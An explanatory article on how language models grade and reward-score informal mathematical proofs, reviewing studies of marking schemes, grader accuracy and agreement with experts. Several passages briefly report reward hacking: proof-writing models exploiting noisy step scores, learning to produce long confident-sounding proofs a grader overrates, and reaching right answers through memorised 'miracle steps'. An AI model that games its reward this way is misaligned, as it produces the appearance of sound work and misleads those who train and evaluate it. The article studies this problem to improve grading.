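# Grading and Reward Modelling of Informal Mathematical Proofs Written by Language Models

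## Informal proofs, graders and reward models

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads, step by step, from statements its reader already accepts to the statement being proved. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and they have improved quickly. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reported that the best model earned 25% of the marks on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest made up entirely of proofs, and that every other model earned less than 5%. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported that by July 2026 systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

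Each of those marks comes from a grader, a person or model that reads a proof and scores it, often using a marking scheme that lists what earns and loses points on that problem. Expert graders are slow and expensive, so automatic graders, which are language models, now do much of the work. The model whose proofs they mark is called the proof writer.

### Informal and formal proofs

An informal proof is one in ordinary mathematical prose, which leaves routine steps to the reader. A classic example shows that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Here is a complete version:

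> Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b are positive whole numbers with no common factor above 1. Squaring gives a² = 2b², so a² is even. If a were odd, say a = 2k + 1, then a² = 4k² + 4k + 1 would be odd. So a is even, say a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c² is even, and b is even by the same argument. So 2 divides both a and b, which contradicts the choice of a and b.

The version in G. H. Hardy and E. M. Wright's textbook is shorter. Wiedijk's *Ten Formal Proof Sketches* quotes the middle of the argument as "Hence a² is even, and therefore a is even." The sentence about odd numbers is missing. This leaves a gap, a step that the text states but does not justify. The step is true, and most readers of a number theory textbook can justify it in their heads.

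Now suppose a writer fills the gap with the rule that whenever a number n divides a², it also divides a. For n = 2, the rule gives the step the proof needs, and the rest follows. The rule is false, however, because 4 divides 6² = 36 and does not divide 6. The same argument with 4 in place of 2 would even show that √4, which is 2, is irrational. So this third version is invalid, although its conclusion is true and only one line is unsound. A hurried grader could easily pass it, since the false rule looks like a slightly more general form of a true one.

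A formal proof can have neither fault. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert, in which a formal proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements of the forms A and "A implies B". A computer can check such a sequence line by line. In practice, people write formal proofs with a proof assistant, software such as Lean that checks every step. *The Seventeen Provers of the World* (Wiedijk) collects proofs that √2 is irrational in seventeen of these systems. In a Lean version that a learner posted for comment (Richard, 2025, *Feedback on proof of Irrational √2*), the claim "if m² is even, then m is even", which Hardy and Wright cover with the word "therefore", is a separate lemma. Lean checks the lemma's short proof, which rests on a fact from Lean's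 library.

Mathematicians nonetheless write almost entirely in prose. Nesterov knows of nobody who has submitted an article with proofs strictly in Hilbert's form. Even the complete version above assumes without proof that every fraction has a lowest form. How much a proof may leave out depends on its readers, and a grader of informal proofs has to judge this for each proof.

### Why checking the final answer is not enough

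Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics came from problems with a numerical answer. A short program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, so no one has to read the working. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, explain that this does not carry over to proofs because many proof problems have no final answer to compare. For example, the first problem of the 2025 USA olympiad fixes two positive integers k and d and asks for a proof that, for every sufficiently large odd n, the digits of nᵏ in base 2n all exceed d. The conclusion is given in the problem, so a grader has only the argument to mark.

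Other problems do have an answer, but finding it is only a small part of solving them. The second problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every sufficiently large n. A contestant can guess the only solution, a = b = 1, after trying a few small numbers, but the difficulty is in proving that no other pair works.

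A model can also reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model whose training had rewarded only final answers, and sorted such cases into six kinds. One kind is numerical coincidence, as when striking out the two sixes in 16/64 leaves the correct value, 1/4. In another, the model finds x = −5 when the correct value is 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. In another, it tests a pattern on three cases and declares it true for all. The "miracle steps" of the title are passages in which a confused derivation suddenly produces the right expression without justification.

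Memory probably explains many of these miracle steps. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems where it had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other kinds of lucky success. If only the final answer is checked, a remembered answer gets the same reward as a derived one.

How often a correct final answer comes with an invalid proof depends heavily on the model. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), human judges read the arguments behind correct final answers to competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had found similar numbers of correct answers, so a ranking by final answers would not have shown the difference in their proofs. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost only 8% of its accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30%,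 and only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

Those models date from 2025, and the fault has probably become rarer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models. A correct answer from a strong model is therefore better evidence of sound reasoning than it used to be, but this doesn't help with problems that have no answer to check.

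### Reinforcement learning and the two jobs of a grade

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward. A training program then makes small changes to the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable and attempts like the low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats over thousands of problems. If the model writes a proof Y for a problem X and receives the reward R(X, Y), training looks for the parameters that maximize the average of R(X, Y).

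For numerical problems, R can come from the short program that compares answers, but for proofs it has to come from a grader. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read proofs and score them 0, 0.5 or 1, and used that score as the reward for a proof writer. A grader in this role is a reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as a function that takes the problem, the reasoning and optional inputs such as a reference answer, and returns a number. Some reward models return only the number, while others, including the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first write a critique and then derive a score from it.

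Grades are thus used in both evaluation and training. In evaluation, a grade measures how good a model is. For example, MathArena, a public set of recent competition problems, checks the final answer where there is one and has judges mark written proofs criterion by criterion, according to AIMS's *MathArena*. In training, the grade is the reward used to update the model it measures.

The difference matters when the grader makes mistakes. If it gives every proof half a point too much, the ranking of models stays the same, and most training is unaffected because it usually depends on how attempts at the same problem compare. If the grader overrates only one kind of proof, such as long, confident-sounding ones, the error in an evaluation affects only the proofs of that kind in the test. In training, the proof writer learns to produce more of them, because the score is the only thing about a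 proof that enters the calculation.

### Scores for whole proofs and for single steps

An outcome reward is a single score for the complete solution, while a process reward scores each intermediate step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the total process reward as the sum of the step scores. An outcome reward for a numerical problem often depends only on the final answer, but for a proof it depends on the entire argument, so the grader still has to read every line.

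Outcome rewards are easy to collect but sparse. A zero for a three-page proof does not show which line was wrong. Process rewards supply that information, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes them as harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit. Someone also has to decide what counts as one step, which is not obvious in prose where a single sentence may contain three inferences.

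As Liu and colleagues explain, some graders score a step for its correctness, and others for its value, the estimated chance that the solution will succeed from that point on. An incorrect step can have high value. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but leads straight to the right answer, 1/4. Graders of proofs should score correctness, because an invalid step spoils the argument even if the conclusion is true.

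The evidence on whether process or outcome rewards work better is mixed. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models on how well they picked the best of up to 500 solutions to a problem, and those trained on step scores did clearly better. Training on verdicts from a large step-scoring model also worked better than training on final-answer checks. The paper attributes this to better handling of solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. But picking a solution is easier than training a model, and Liu and colleagues report that the advantage of process rewards is less clear in reinforcement learning. Outcome rewards can do better there, and proof-writing and other models may severely exploit noisy step scores.

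*DeepSeekMath-V2* scores a whole proof at one of three levels. A proof earns 1 if it is complete and rigorous with every logical step clearly justified, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it contains a fatal error or a critical gap. The complete proof about √2 should earn 1. Two graders could both read Hardy and Wright's version correctly and still score it differently. One who applies the rule about omitted details literally would give it 0.5, and one who thinks that the evenness of *a* needs no comment at this level would give it 1.

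### Measuring agreement

To find out how good an automatic grader is, researchers compare its marks with those of experts on the same proofs. Most of the studies use the scale of the major olympiads, from 0 for no progress to 7 for a complete solution. Suppose that experts and an automatic grader mark four proofs as follows:

| Proof | Expert mark | Grader's mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 0 |
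| B | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the differences, ignoring sign, which here is (0 + 1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 0.75. The bias is the average with signs included, here +0.75, so this grader is generous. The two figures are equal only because none of its marks is below the expert's. If it had given proof C a 0, the differences would be 0, +1, −1 and 0, the mean absolute error would be 0.5, and the bias would be 0. A grader with zero bias can therefore still give inaccurate individual marks. The share within one point is the fraction of marks that differ from the expert's by at most one point, here three out of four.

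All three figures can make a grader look better than it is when most of the proofs are bad. If nine out of ten proofs deserve 0 and one deserves 7, a grader that gives everything 0 without reading it is within one point on 90% of the proofs and has a mean absolute error of only 0.7, even though it misses the only good proof.

Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for this. It compares the disagreement between two sets of marks with the disagreement expected by chance. It squares each disagreement, so a mark two points off counts four times as much as a mark one point off. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of its main measures. In the table, the squared differences add up to 0 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. If the grader's four marks were shuffled at random among the four proofs, the sum would average 74. Kappa is therefore 1 − 5/74, or about 0.93.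 Identical marks give a kappa of 1, and marks that agree no better than shuffled ones give 0. The grader that awards 0 to everything has a kappa of 0, because shuffling its marks changes nothing.

Each of these measures treats the expert's mark as the truth, but experts do not always agree. Ospanov and colleagues had two experts mark 48 solutions to the problems of the 2025 USA olympiad. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. In the data of Ma and colleagues, experts who marked the same proof differed by more than one point in 12.5% of cases, even after a session to align their standards. Dekoninck and colleagues asked judges only whether a proof was correct, and pairs of judges still disagreed on almost one proof in ten.

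Some disagreement between judges is plain error. Dekoninck and colleagues traced most of their disagreements to a mistake in the proof that one judge had overlooked. If all the disagreement were error, and the judges erred independently, each would be wrong about 5% of the time, and more careful reading would bring their grades closer. But careful reading does not settle every case. In a test of AI systems on hard mathematics, expert graders met at Harvard for two days and accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some answers fell right on the edge of that standard, which left the final scores slightly uncertain. An automatic grader trained on such marks learns one side of a disagreement as if it were fact, and a model trained to write proofs using that grader's scores learns to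 meet that side's standard.

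## How a prompted model marks a proof

The simplest automatic grader is a general-purpose language model with no special training in marking. It receives a prompt containing the problem and the proof, and replies with a mark. The prompt may also contain a reference solution, which is a known correct proof, and a marking scheme for that problem.

### The prompt and the reply

Ma and colleagues published their prompts. The fullest one gives the grader a reference solution and a marking scheme, and instructs it to treat the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script". The grader should first check whether the reasoning is valid, then consider any constraints in the problem, then the scheme, and finally the reference solution. An intermediate claim earns points only if the proof justifies it.

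The model's reply begins with a whole-number score from 0 to 7, followed by an assessment explaining where the points came from and a numbered list of errors. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, works through the proof before writing any of this. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, has no reasoning stage, so it gives a score before it has written any analysis. This may be one reason it was the least accurate of the six graders in the study.

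### Marking one proof

The second problem of the 2025 USA olympiad concerns a real polynomial P of degree n with no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some positive k smaller than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root. For example, if k = 2 and P = (x² + 1)(x² + 4), the only real quadratic factors of P, apart from constant multiples, are x² + 1 and x² + 4. Both lack an x term, and all four roots of P are nonreal.

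The reference solution supposes that every root is real and reaches a contradiction in four steps:

1. Keep only k + 1 of the roots. Any factor of the smaller polynomial also divides P, so it is enough to treat the case n = k + 1.
2. Write P as (x + r₁)(x + r₂)…(x + rₙ). Leaving out one bracket at a time gives n polynomials of degree k, each with a zero coefficient. The zero cannot be the first or the last coefficient, so only n − 2 positions remain, and two of the n polynomials must have a zero in the same position, say at xᵐ.
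3. Suppose these two are the ones without x + r₁ and without x + r₂. Let Q be the product of all the other brackets, with coefficients c at xᵐ and d at xᵐ⁻¹. Multiplying out gives d + r₂c = 0 and d + r₁c = 0. Since r₁ ≠ r₂, both c and d are zero.
4. Q therefore has two neighbouring zero coefficients, which is impossible for a polynomial whose roots are all real and distinct. By Rolle's theorem, a derivative has a root between any two roots of the original, so every derivative of Q also has distinct real roots. But differentiating Q often enough gives a polynomial whose last two coefficients are zero, and 0 is then a repeated root.

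Ma and colleagues' marking scheme for this problem divides the 7 points as follows:

| Part of the scheme | Rule |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 1 point for step 1 and 2 points each for steps 2, 3 and 4, with 1 point for a partial proof of step 4 |
| Caps | At most 6 if step 1 lacks justification, 5 if the argument in step 4 is flawed, 3 if the proof stops after step 2 |
| Deduction | 1 point for a minor gap, such as not using r₁ ≠ r₂ |
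| Zero credit | Simplifying without justification, merely stating theorems, giving only specific examples, noting that the roots are nonzero |

A proof might complete steps 1 and 2 but, in step 3, go straight from the two equations to c = d = 0 without mentioning that r₁ and r₂ differ. In step 4 it might differentiate Q until 0 is a repeated root and claim a contradiction without explaining why the derivatives of Q should have distinct roots. The checkpoints would give 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6. The omission in step 3 would cost 1 point, and the flaw in step 4 would cap the mark at 5. Ma and colleagues' rules for schemes allow only the largest deduction, and either one gives a mark of 5.

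Another careful grader could give 6 by judging the fact about derivatives too familiar to need stating. Step 4 would then earn its full 2 points, and only the omission in step 3 would count. A grader who forgot that deductions are not cumulative would apply the cap, subtract another point and give 4. The scheme is also slightly inconsistent, because it awards 1 point for a partial proof of step 4, but the cap removes that point from an otherwise perfect solution if the grader regards "partial" as "flawed".

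### How much the extra material helps

To measure such choices, Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, a set of 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each wrote one proof per problem, which made 435 proofs. Experts marked them from 0 to 7. Most were poor, with a median mark of 1. Six models then marked the same proofs with four kinds of context. The table gives the mean absolute error of each grader, in points:

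| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |

Without context, every grader was too generous. The bias of o3 was +0.924 without context and −0.008 with both documents. This generosity was mainly a problem with bad proofs. When a proof deserved 0 to 2 points, o3 without context gave it 1.7 too many on average. For good proofs, by contrast, adding the two documents raised o3's marks by 0.8. In one case from the 2022 Putnam competition for undergraduates, o3 without context called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With the documents, it pointed out that a central inequality fails for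 some values and gave the proof 1.

A grader that cannot solve a problem cannot determine how much of an unfinished proof is missing. When o3 graded without context, it over-marked by an average of 1.4 points on problems where its own proofs earned 2 points or less. A reference solution gives one complete proof but does not specify how many points partial progress should earn. It barely helped DeepSeek-R1, whose bias was still +2.45 with a reference solution but fell to +0.42 with a marking scheme.

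*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) found the same pattern when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded proofs that a dozen models had written for the 2025 international and USA olympiads. Given only the problem and the proof, the grader had a mean absolute error of 2.32, worse than the 1.87 from giving every proof the average mark. It almost never gave a mark below 3, even to worthless proofs. Adding a reference solution similar to the proof lowered the error only to 2.27. When the model first turned the reference solution into a marking scheme, the error fell to between 1.26 and 1.50, depending on how the scheme distributed the points.

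This workflow, RefGrader, has five steps. The model sorts known solutions of the problem into groups, picks the group most similar to the proof, breaks that solution into its main ideas, divides 7 points among them and marks the proof. Only the matching and marking need repeating for each new proof. The best version gave points for milestones, which are intermediate statements equivalent to those in the reference. On a second set of problems, proposed for the international olympiad, a reference alone helped somewhat more (from 1.76 to 1.58), but the scheme was again better, at 1.19 to 1.36.

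Ma and colleagues' table also shows that five of the six graders did better with the scheme alone than with both documents. Only o3 did better with both, probably because of how the prompts were worded. The scheme-only prompt requires the grader to follow the scheme exactly, while the usual prompt with both documents permits departures from it. Under a strict prompt with both documents, o3's error was 1.095, slightly worse than with the scheme alone, and Gemini and o4-mini also did slightly worse. These differences could be chance, but they give no sign that a reference solution adds anything to a scheme, perhaps because the schemes were based on the reference solutions and already list their main steps.

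### Strict and flexible instructions

Strict instructions helped the weaker graders but not o3. Flexible instructions let the grader match an unusual argument to an equivalent checkpoint. Replacing them with strict ones raised o3's error from 0.964 to 1.095, but cut Gemini's from 1.342 to 1.231 and o4-mini's from 1.367 to 1.266, mostly by making these two graders less generous. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that a strong model can apply a scheme with judgment, while a weaker one uses the freedom to award undeserved points.

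But strict instructions made all three models worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. A strict grader can therefore give more accurate marks on average and still be worse at picking the best proof.

*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) reports that even minor changes in phrasing caused significant variation in the marks models gave to undergraduate proofs. Grading improved when the team simplified the scheme so that each mark had one defining strength and one limitation. Ospanov and colleagues tried three published prompts on four models from 2025 and 2026. In single runs, Ma and colleagues' prompt produced the marks closest to the experts' for every model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its kappa was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for the prompt from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which uses only the marks 0, 1, 6 and 7.

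### Repeated and staged grading

A model may give the same proof different marks on different runs. Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times on each proof with both documents. The average error was 0.981 for single runs and 0.926 for the median of the five marks. Averaging the marks gave an error of 0.940 but left fewer final marks within one point of the expert's, probably because averages can be fractions. For example, if the expert gives 7, an average of 5.8 is more than a point away, while a median of 6 is not. Ma and colleagues call the combination of o3, both documents, flexible instructions and several runs ProofGrader.

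Repeated grading helps much less than a marking scheme does, and other studies also found little benefit from repetition. Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from averaging repeated runs, except in one version of their workflow. In Ospanov and colleagues' tests, a majority vote over 16 runs raised kappa by only about 5% over a single run when the grader had both documents. Repetition reduces random errors but cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

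Dividing the work into stages helped even less. In one design, the grader decided whether the proof was correct and listed its mistakes, then used that list to choose a mark. This lowered o4-mini's grading error from 1.367 to 1.245 but raised o3's from 0.964 to 1.065. In another, the grader marked the proof, criticized its own marking and then gave a final verdict. For o3, the criticism lowered the grading error slightly, from 1.107 to 1.055, and the final verdict brought no further improvement. For o4-mini, the final marks were a little worse than the initial ones.

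ProofGrader still marked 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. Some of the over-marked proofs closely followed the structure of the marking scheme but had a false central claim. In others, ProofGrader treated a false claim as true but unjustified. Among the under-marked proofs, one by DeepSeek-R1 began with incorrect equations, abandoned them and then solved the problem correctly. A human marks the final argument in such a case, but ProofGrader also penalized the false start. It sometimes penalized the same error twice, by withholding a checkpoint and then applying a deduction.

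### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

A grader can be used for best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n proofs of a statement and the grader picks the one it scores highest. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. The proofs picked by a simple pass/fail grader had an average expert mark of 2.48, while those picked by ProofGrader averaged 4.14. Always choosing the proof that the experts marked highest would have given an average of 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the pass/fail grader and the best possible selection.

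A pass/fail grader cannot rank proofs that receive the same verdict. If all 16 attempts at a hard problem fail, a nearly finished proof gets the same score as a worthless one. The grader can also reject a proof for a small slip. In a 2026 conference presentation, Ma and colleagues describe a proof for the fourth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that experts gave 6 out of 7. The pass/fail grader failed it for an incorrect inequality and a false side claim, while the grader using the full scale also gave it 6.

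However, the scale explains only part of the difference between 2.48 and 4.14. The pass/fail graders had at most a reference solution, while ProofGrader also had a marking scheme and used five runs. A grader that used the full scale but had no context did much worse than ProofGrader. The comparison also counts partial progress as success, but replacing a proof worth 0 with one worth 3 does not help someone who needs a finished proof.

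### Proofs that take another route

A scheme built from one solution can be unfair to a proof that works differently. Ma and colleagues address this by prompting the model that writes the scheme to include parallel lists of checkpoints where the official solution or a student's proof allows more than one approach. The proof receives the highest total from any single list. The scheme for the polynomial problem accepts two proofs of step 4, one with Rolle's theorem and one with Descartes' rule of signs, which bounds the number of real roots by counting sign changes among the coefficients.

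Full marks for a complete proof by another route are easy to justify, because the grader doesn't need checkpoints to mark it. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, told its human graders to give full credit in this case. An unfinished proof by another route is harder to mark, because the grader has to decide how much of the problem it has solved, and the scheme may offer nothing to compare it with. Under the prompt in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, partial results that the guidelines do not mention generally earn nothing. This makes marks more consistent, but a promising new idea can get 0, the same mark as an attempt with no merit.

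RefGrader avoids part of the problem by building its marking scheme from the known solution that most resembles the proof. This works only if somebody has already published a similar solution. The system described in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which rewrites its own grader's instructions, also came to allow other approaches. An early revision made the grader strict and had it look for key steps from the guidelines. A later one, which brought its marks closer to human marks, added credit for proofs that differ from the reference or cite standard results briefly.

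### Schemes written by a model

Official marking schemes are rarely public, so Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write schemes from the problems and reference solutions. Experts judged about 85% of the final schemes reasonable and of high quality. Their most serious complaint was that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula. Some also deducted points for small calculation errors, against the prompt's instructions.

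The schemes also tended to follow the official solution too closely. For one problem from another American olympiad, the organizers gave partial credit based on the strength of the bound a contestant proved. The model's scheme gave it for steps of the official solution, so a contestant who proved a weaker but useful bound in another way could have received less credit.

The experts who marked ProofBench used the same schemes as the automatic graders, though they did not have to follow them rigidly. o3's error rose from 0.964 to 1.156 when Ma and colleagues replaced each scheme with a new one from the same model and prompt, and to 1.196 when they used schemes written by o3. Part of the grader's accuracy therefore came from sharing a scheme with the experts. An error of about 1.2 is probably more realistic against experts who divide the points their own way. The ProofBench experts could also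 consult an AI-written judgment of each proof, which may have brought their marks closer to the automatic ones.

The method has spread anyway. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, write marking schemes this way for about 5,000 problems. They used these problems to train a small proof-writing model.

### Newer graders

ProofBench and RefGrader used models from 2024 and 2025 as graders, and much stronger models now exist. Ospanov and colleagues (October 2026) found that a reference solution and marking scheme together still helped on average, raising kappa by 0.06. Without them, no model's kappa exceeded 0.53. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without the documents, because they failed to follow the reference solution and made up content. The study also proposes MABGrader, which has a model argue for every possible mark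 and then judge the arguments.

For a plain pass/fail decision, a reference solution without a marking scheme may be enough, and the grader can be cheap. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared models on 200 olympiad proofs, counting a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human decision on 85.5% of the proofs, and the freely downloadable GPT-OSS-120B on 87.5%. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%. Marking all 200 cost $32.45 with Claude and $0.32 with GPT-OSS. The test was too small to show which model is better, but it provides no evidence that paying a hundred times more improves pass/fail grading.

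Using several different models lets the user choose whether to risk more wrong passes or more wrong failures. Grayzel had three cheap models vote on the full set of 1,000 proofs. When a pass required only a majority, the vote passed about 107 proofs that humans had failed and failed about 30 that humans had passed. When a pass required all three votes, there were 45 wrong passes and 76 wrong failures. Grayzel repeated the test on ProofBench and found the same trade-off, although the ranking of the three models was reversed.

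These graders could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, which caused many of their apparent mistakes. All three passed 45 proofs that humans failed, and 32 of those had a human mark of 4 or 5. A grader that judged such a proof correctly could not give it a 4 or 5, and if it rounded up to 6, the proof passed.

Partial credit also matters less as proof writers improve. In ProofBench, even the strongest writers earned 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that by May 2026 GPT-5.5 had earned 98% on that year's USA olympiad. A jury of models marked those proofs, and people then reviewed every solution by hand because model graders can be biased. When nearly every proof is complete or close to it, the grader rarely has to measure partial progress and mainly has to find the occasional serious error in an argument that otherwise looks finished.

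## How well automatic grades match expert grades

Experts sometimes disagree about a proof, so no automatic grader can match all of them. A reasonable target is for the grader's marks to differ from an expert's by no more than a second expert's would.

### How far experts agree with each other

Four datasets record how well automatic grades match expert grades. They include ProofBench (Ma and colleagues), the Open Proof Corpus (Dekoninck and colleagues) and Trojan-Bench (Ospanov and colleagues). For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 judges marked 5,062 model-written proofs as pass or fail. All the judges were former contestants or finalists in national selection for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Trojan-Bench consists of correct olympiad solutions with planted errors.

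The fourth dataset, *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), contains 77 research-level problems from professional mathematicians. Each problem's author scores the models' answers from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution) and answers eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contains incorrect logic. The best model, GPT-5.4, completely solved 49% of the problems.

| Dataset | What several experts marked | Scale | Agreement |
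|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBench | 41% of 435 competition proofs | 0–7 | 87.5% within one point |
| Trojan-Bench, hand-planted errors | 48 solutions | 0–7 | 58% identical, 85% within one point, weighted kappa 0.76 |
| Trojan-Bench, model-planted errors | 50 solutions | 0–7 | 51% identical, 100% within one point, weighted kappa 0.78 |
| Open Proof Corpus | About 10% of 5,062 competition proofs | Pass/fail | 90.4% identical |
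| IMProofBench, overall progress | Answers to 43 questions | 0–3 | 56.2% identical, 89.6% within one point |
| IMProofBench, correct end result | Same answers | Yes/no | 93.7% identical |
| IMProofBench, mathematical insight | Same answers | Yes/no | 68.9% identical |
| IMProofBench, incorrect logic | Same answers | Yes/no | 66.7% identical |

These percentages are not directly comparable, partly because the scales differ. Two people who picked marks at random would be within one point of each other 34% of the time on a scale from 0 to 7, but 62.5% of the time on a scale from 0 to 3. The 89.6% from IMProofBench is therefore less impressive than the 87.5% from ProofBench. The Open Proof Corpus uses pass/fail marks and has an overall pass rate of 43%. Two judges who passed proofs at random at that rate would agree 51% of the time.

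The proofs in ProofBench and Trojan-Bench also differ. At least half of those in ProofBench earned 0 or 1, and experts probably agree easily that a proof is worthless. Ospanov and colleagues made the Trojan-Bench solutions by drawing target marks at random and planting errors to match, so more of them deserve partial credit. Most of these solutions also keep large parts of a correct human proof, so agreement on them may not carry over to proofs that a model wrote from scratch.

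Grading rules and graders' knowledge of the problem also affected agreement. The ProofBench experts shared a marking scheme, and judges for the Open Proof Corpus could decline a proof that they found too convoluted or outside their expertise. In IMProofBench, the second grader usually knew less about the problem than its author did. Schmitt and colleagues found that second graders sometimes failed an answer because they did not know that a result it cited was real.

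Comparisons within IMProofBench are more reliable because the same people judged the same answers. They nearly always agreed on whether the final answer was correct, but disagreed a third of the time on whether the reasoning was correct. An expert's explanation is therefore a less certain target for an automatic grader to reproduce than an expert's verdict.

### Pass/fail verdicts

Early results for automatic graders were poor, as in *Proof or Bluff?*, the MathArena team's study of the 2025 USA olympiad. Dekoninck and colleagues got much better results later that year. They point out that the earlier study covered few problems, used older models and asked for a numerical mark, which is harder to get right than a pass/fail verdict. They also worked hard to write clear prompts.

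The test set contained 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, 36% of them correct. Grades from OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human grades on 89.3% of the proofs in a single run, and on 90.8% with a vote over five runs. Human judges agreed with each other about as often (90.4%), although that figure comes from a different sample of the corpus.

Since most of the proofs were wrong, a grader that marked every proof wrong would have scored 64%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without a reasoning stage, scored 61.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6% and o3 scored 83.1%. Giving the graders a reference solution made little difference. GPT-5 went from 89.3% to 89.0% and o3 from 83.1% to 85.9%, and neither change was statistically significant.

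Dekoninck and colleagues also had four models judge each other's proofs and their own. Three of the four were least accurate when judging their own proofs. For example, o3 gave the right verdict on 76.9% of its own proofs and on 85% to 88% of the other models' proofs. A model that makes a mistake while writing a proof may well repeat it while checking the proof.

### High correlations and poor individual marks

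*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports two results that seem to contradict each other. In the first, ProofAutoGrader, which is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro given a reference solution and grading guidelines, marked 840 proofs that 14 models had written for 60 olympiad-style problems. The models' average marks from ProofAutoGrader correlated strongly with their averages from human experts, at 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of averages, plotted against each other, lay exactly on a rising straight line.

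The second result comes from IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with expert marks. A model sorts each proof into one of four classes: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The classes are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind ProofAutoGrader, was right 44.3% of the time.

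Part of the difference is that the graders in the second test saw only the problem and the proof. The rest comes from averaging. Suppose a grader's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. About a third of its marks would be more than 2 points off, but the error in a model's average over 30 proofs would have a standard deviation of only 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. On the easier problems, the models' expert averages ranged from 0.8 to 6.2 points out of 7, so errors of that size would hardly affect the ranking. The correlation between the grader's averages and the experts' would be about 0.98, higher than ProofAutoGrader's.

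Correlation also ignores any bias that is the same for every model.

The grader's errors matter more when the models are closer in quality. ProofAutoGrader's correlation with expert grades fell to 0.87 on 170 internal Google systems, probably because many of these systems were similar. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports that the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors or penalised correct but unconventional solutions too heavily. It recommends adding human checking when individual marks have to be accurate.

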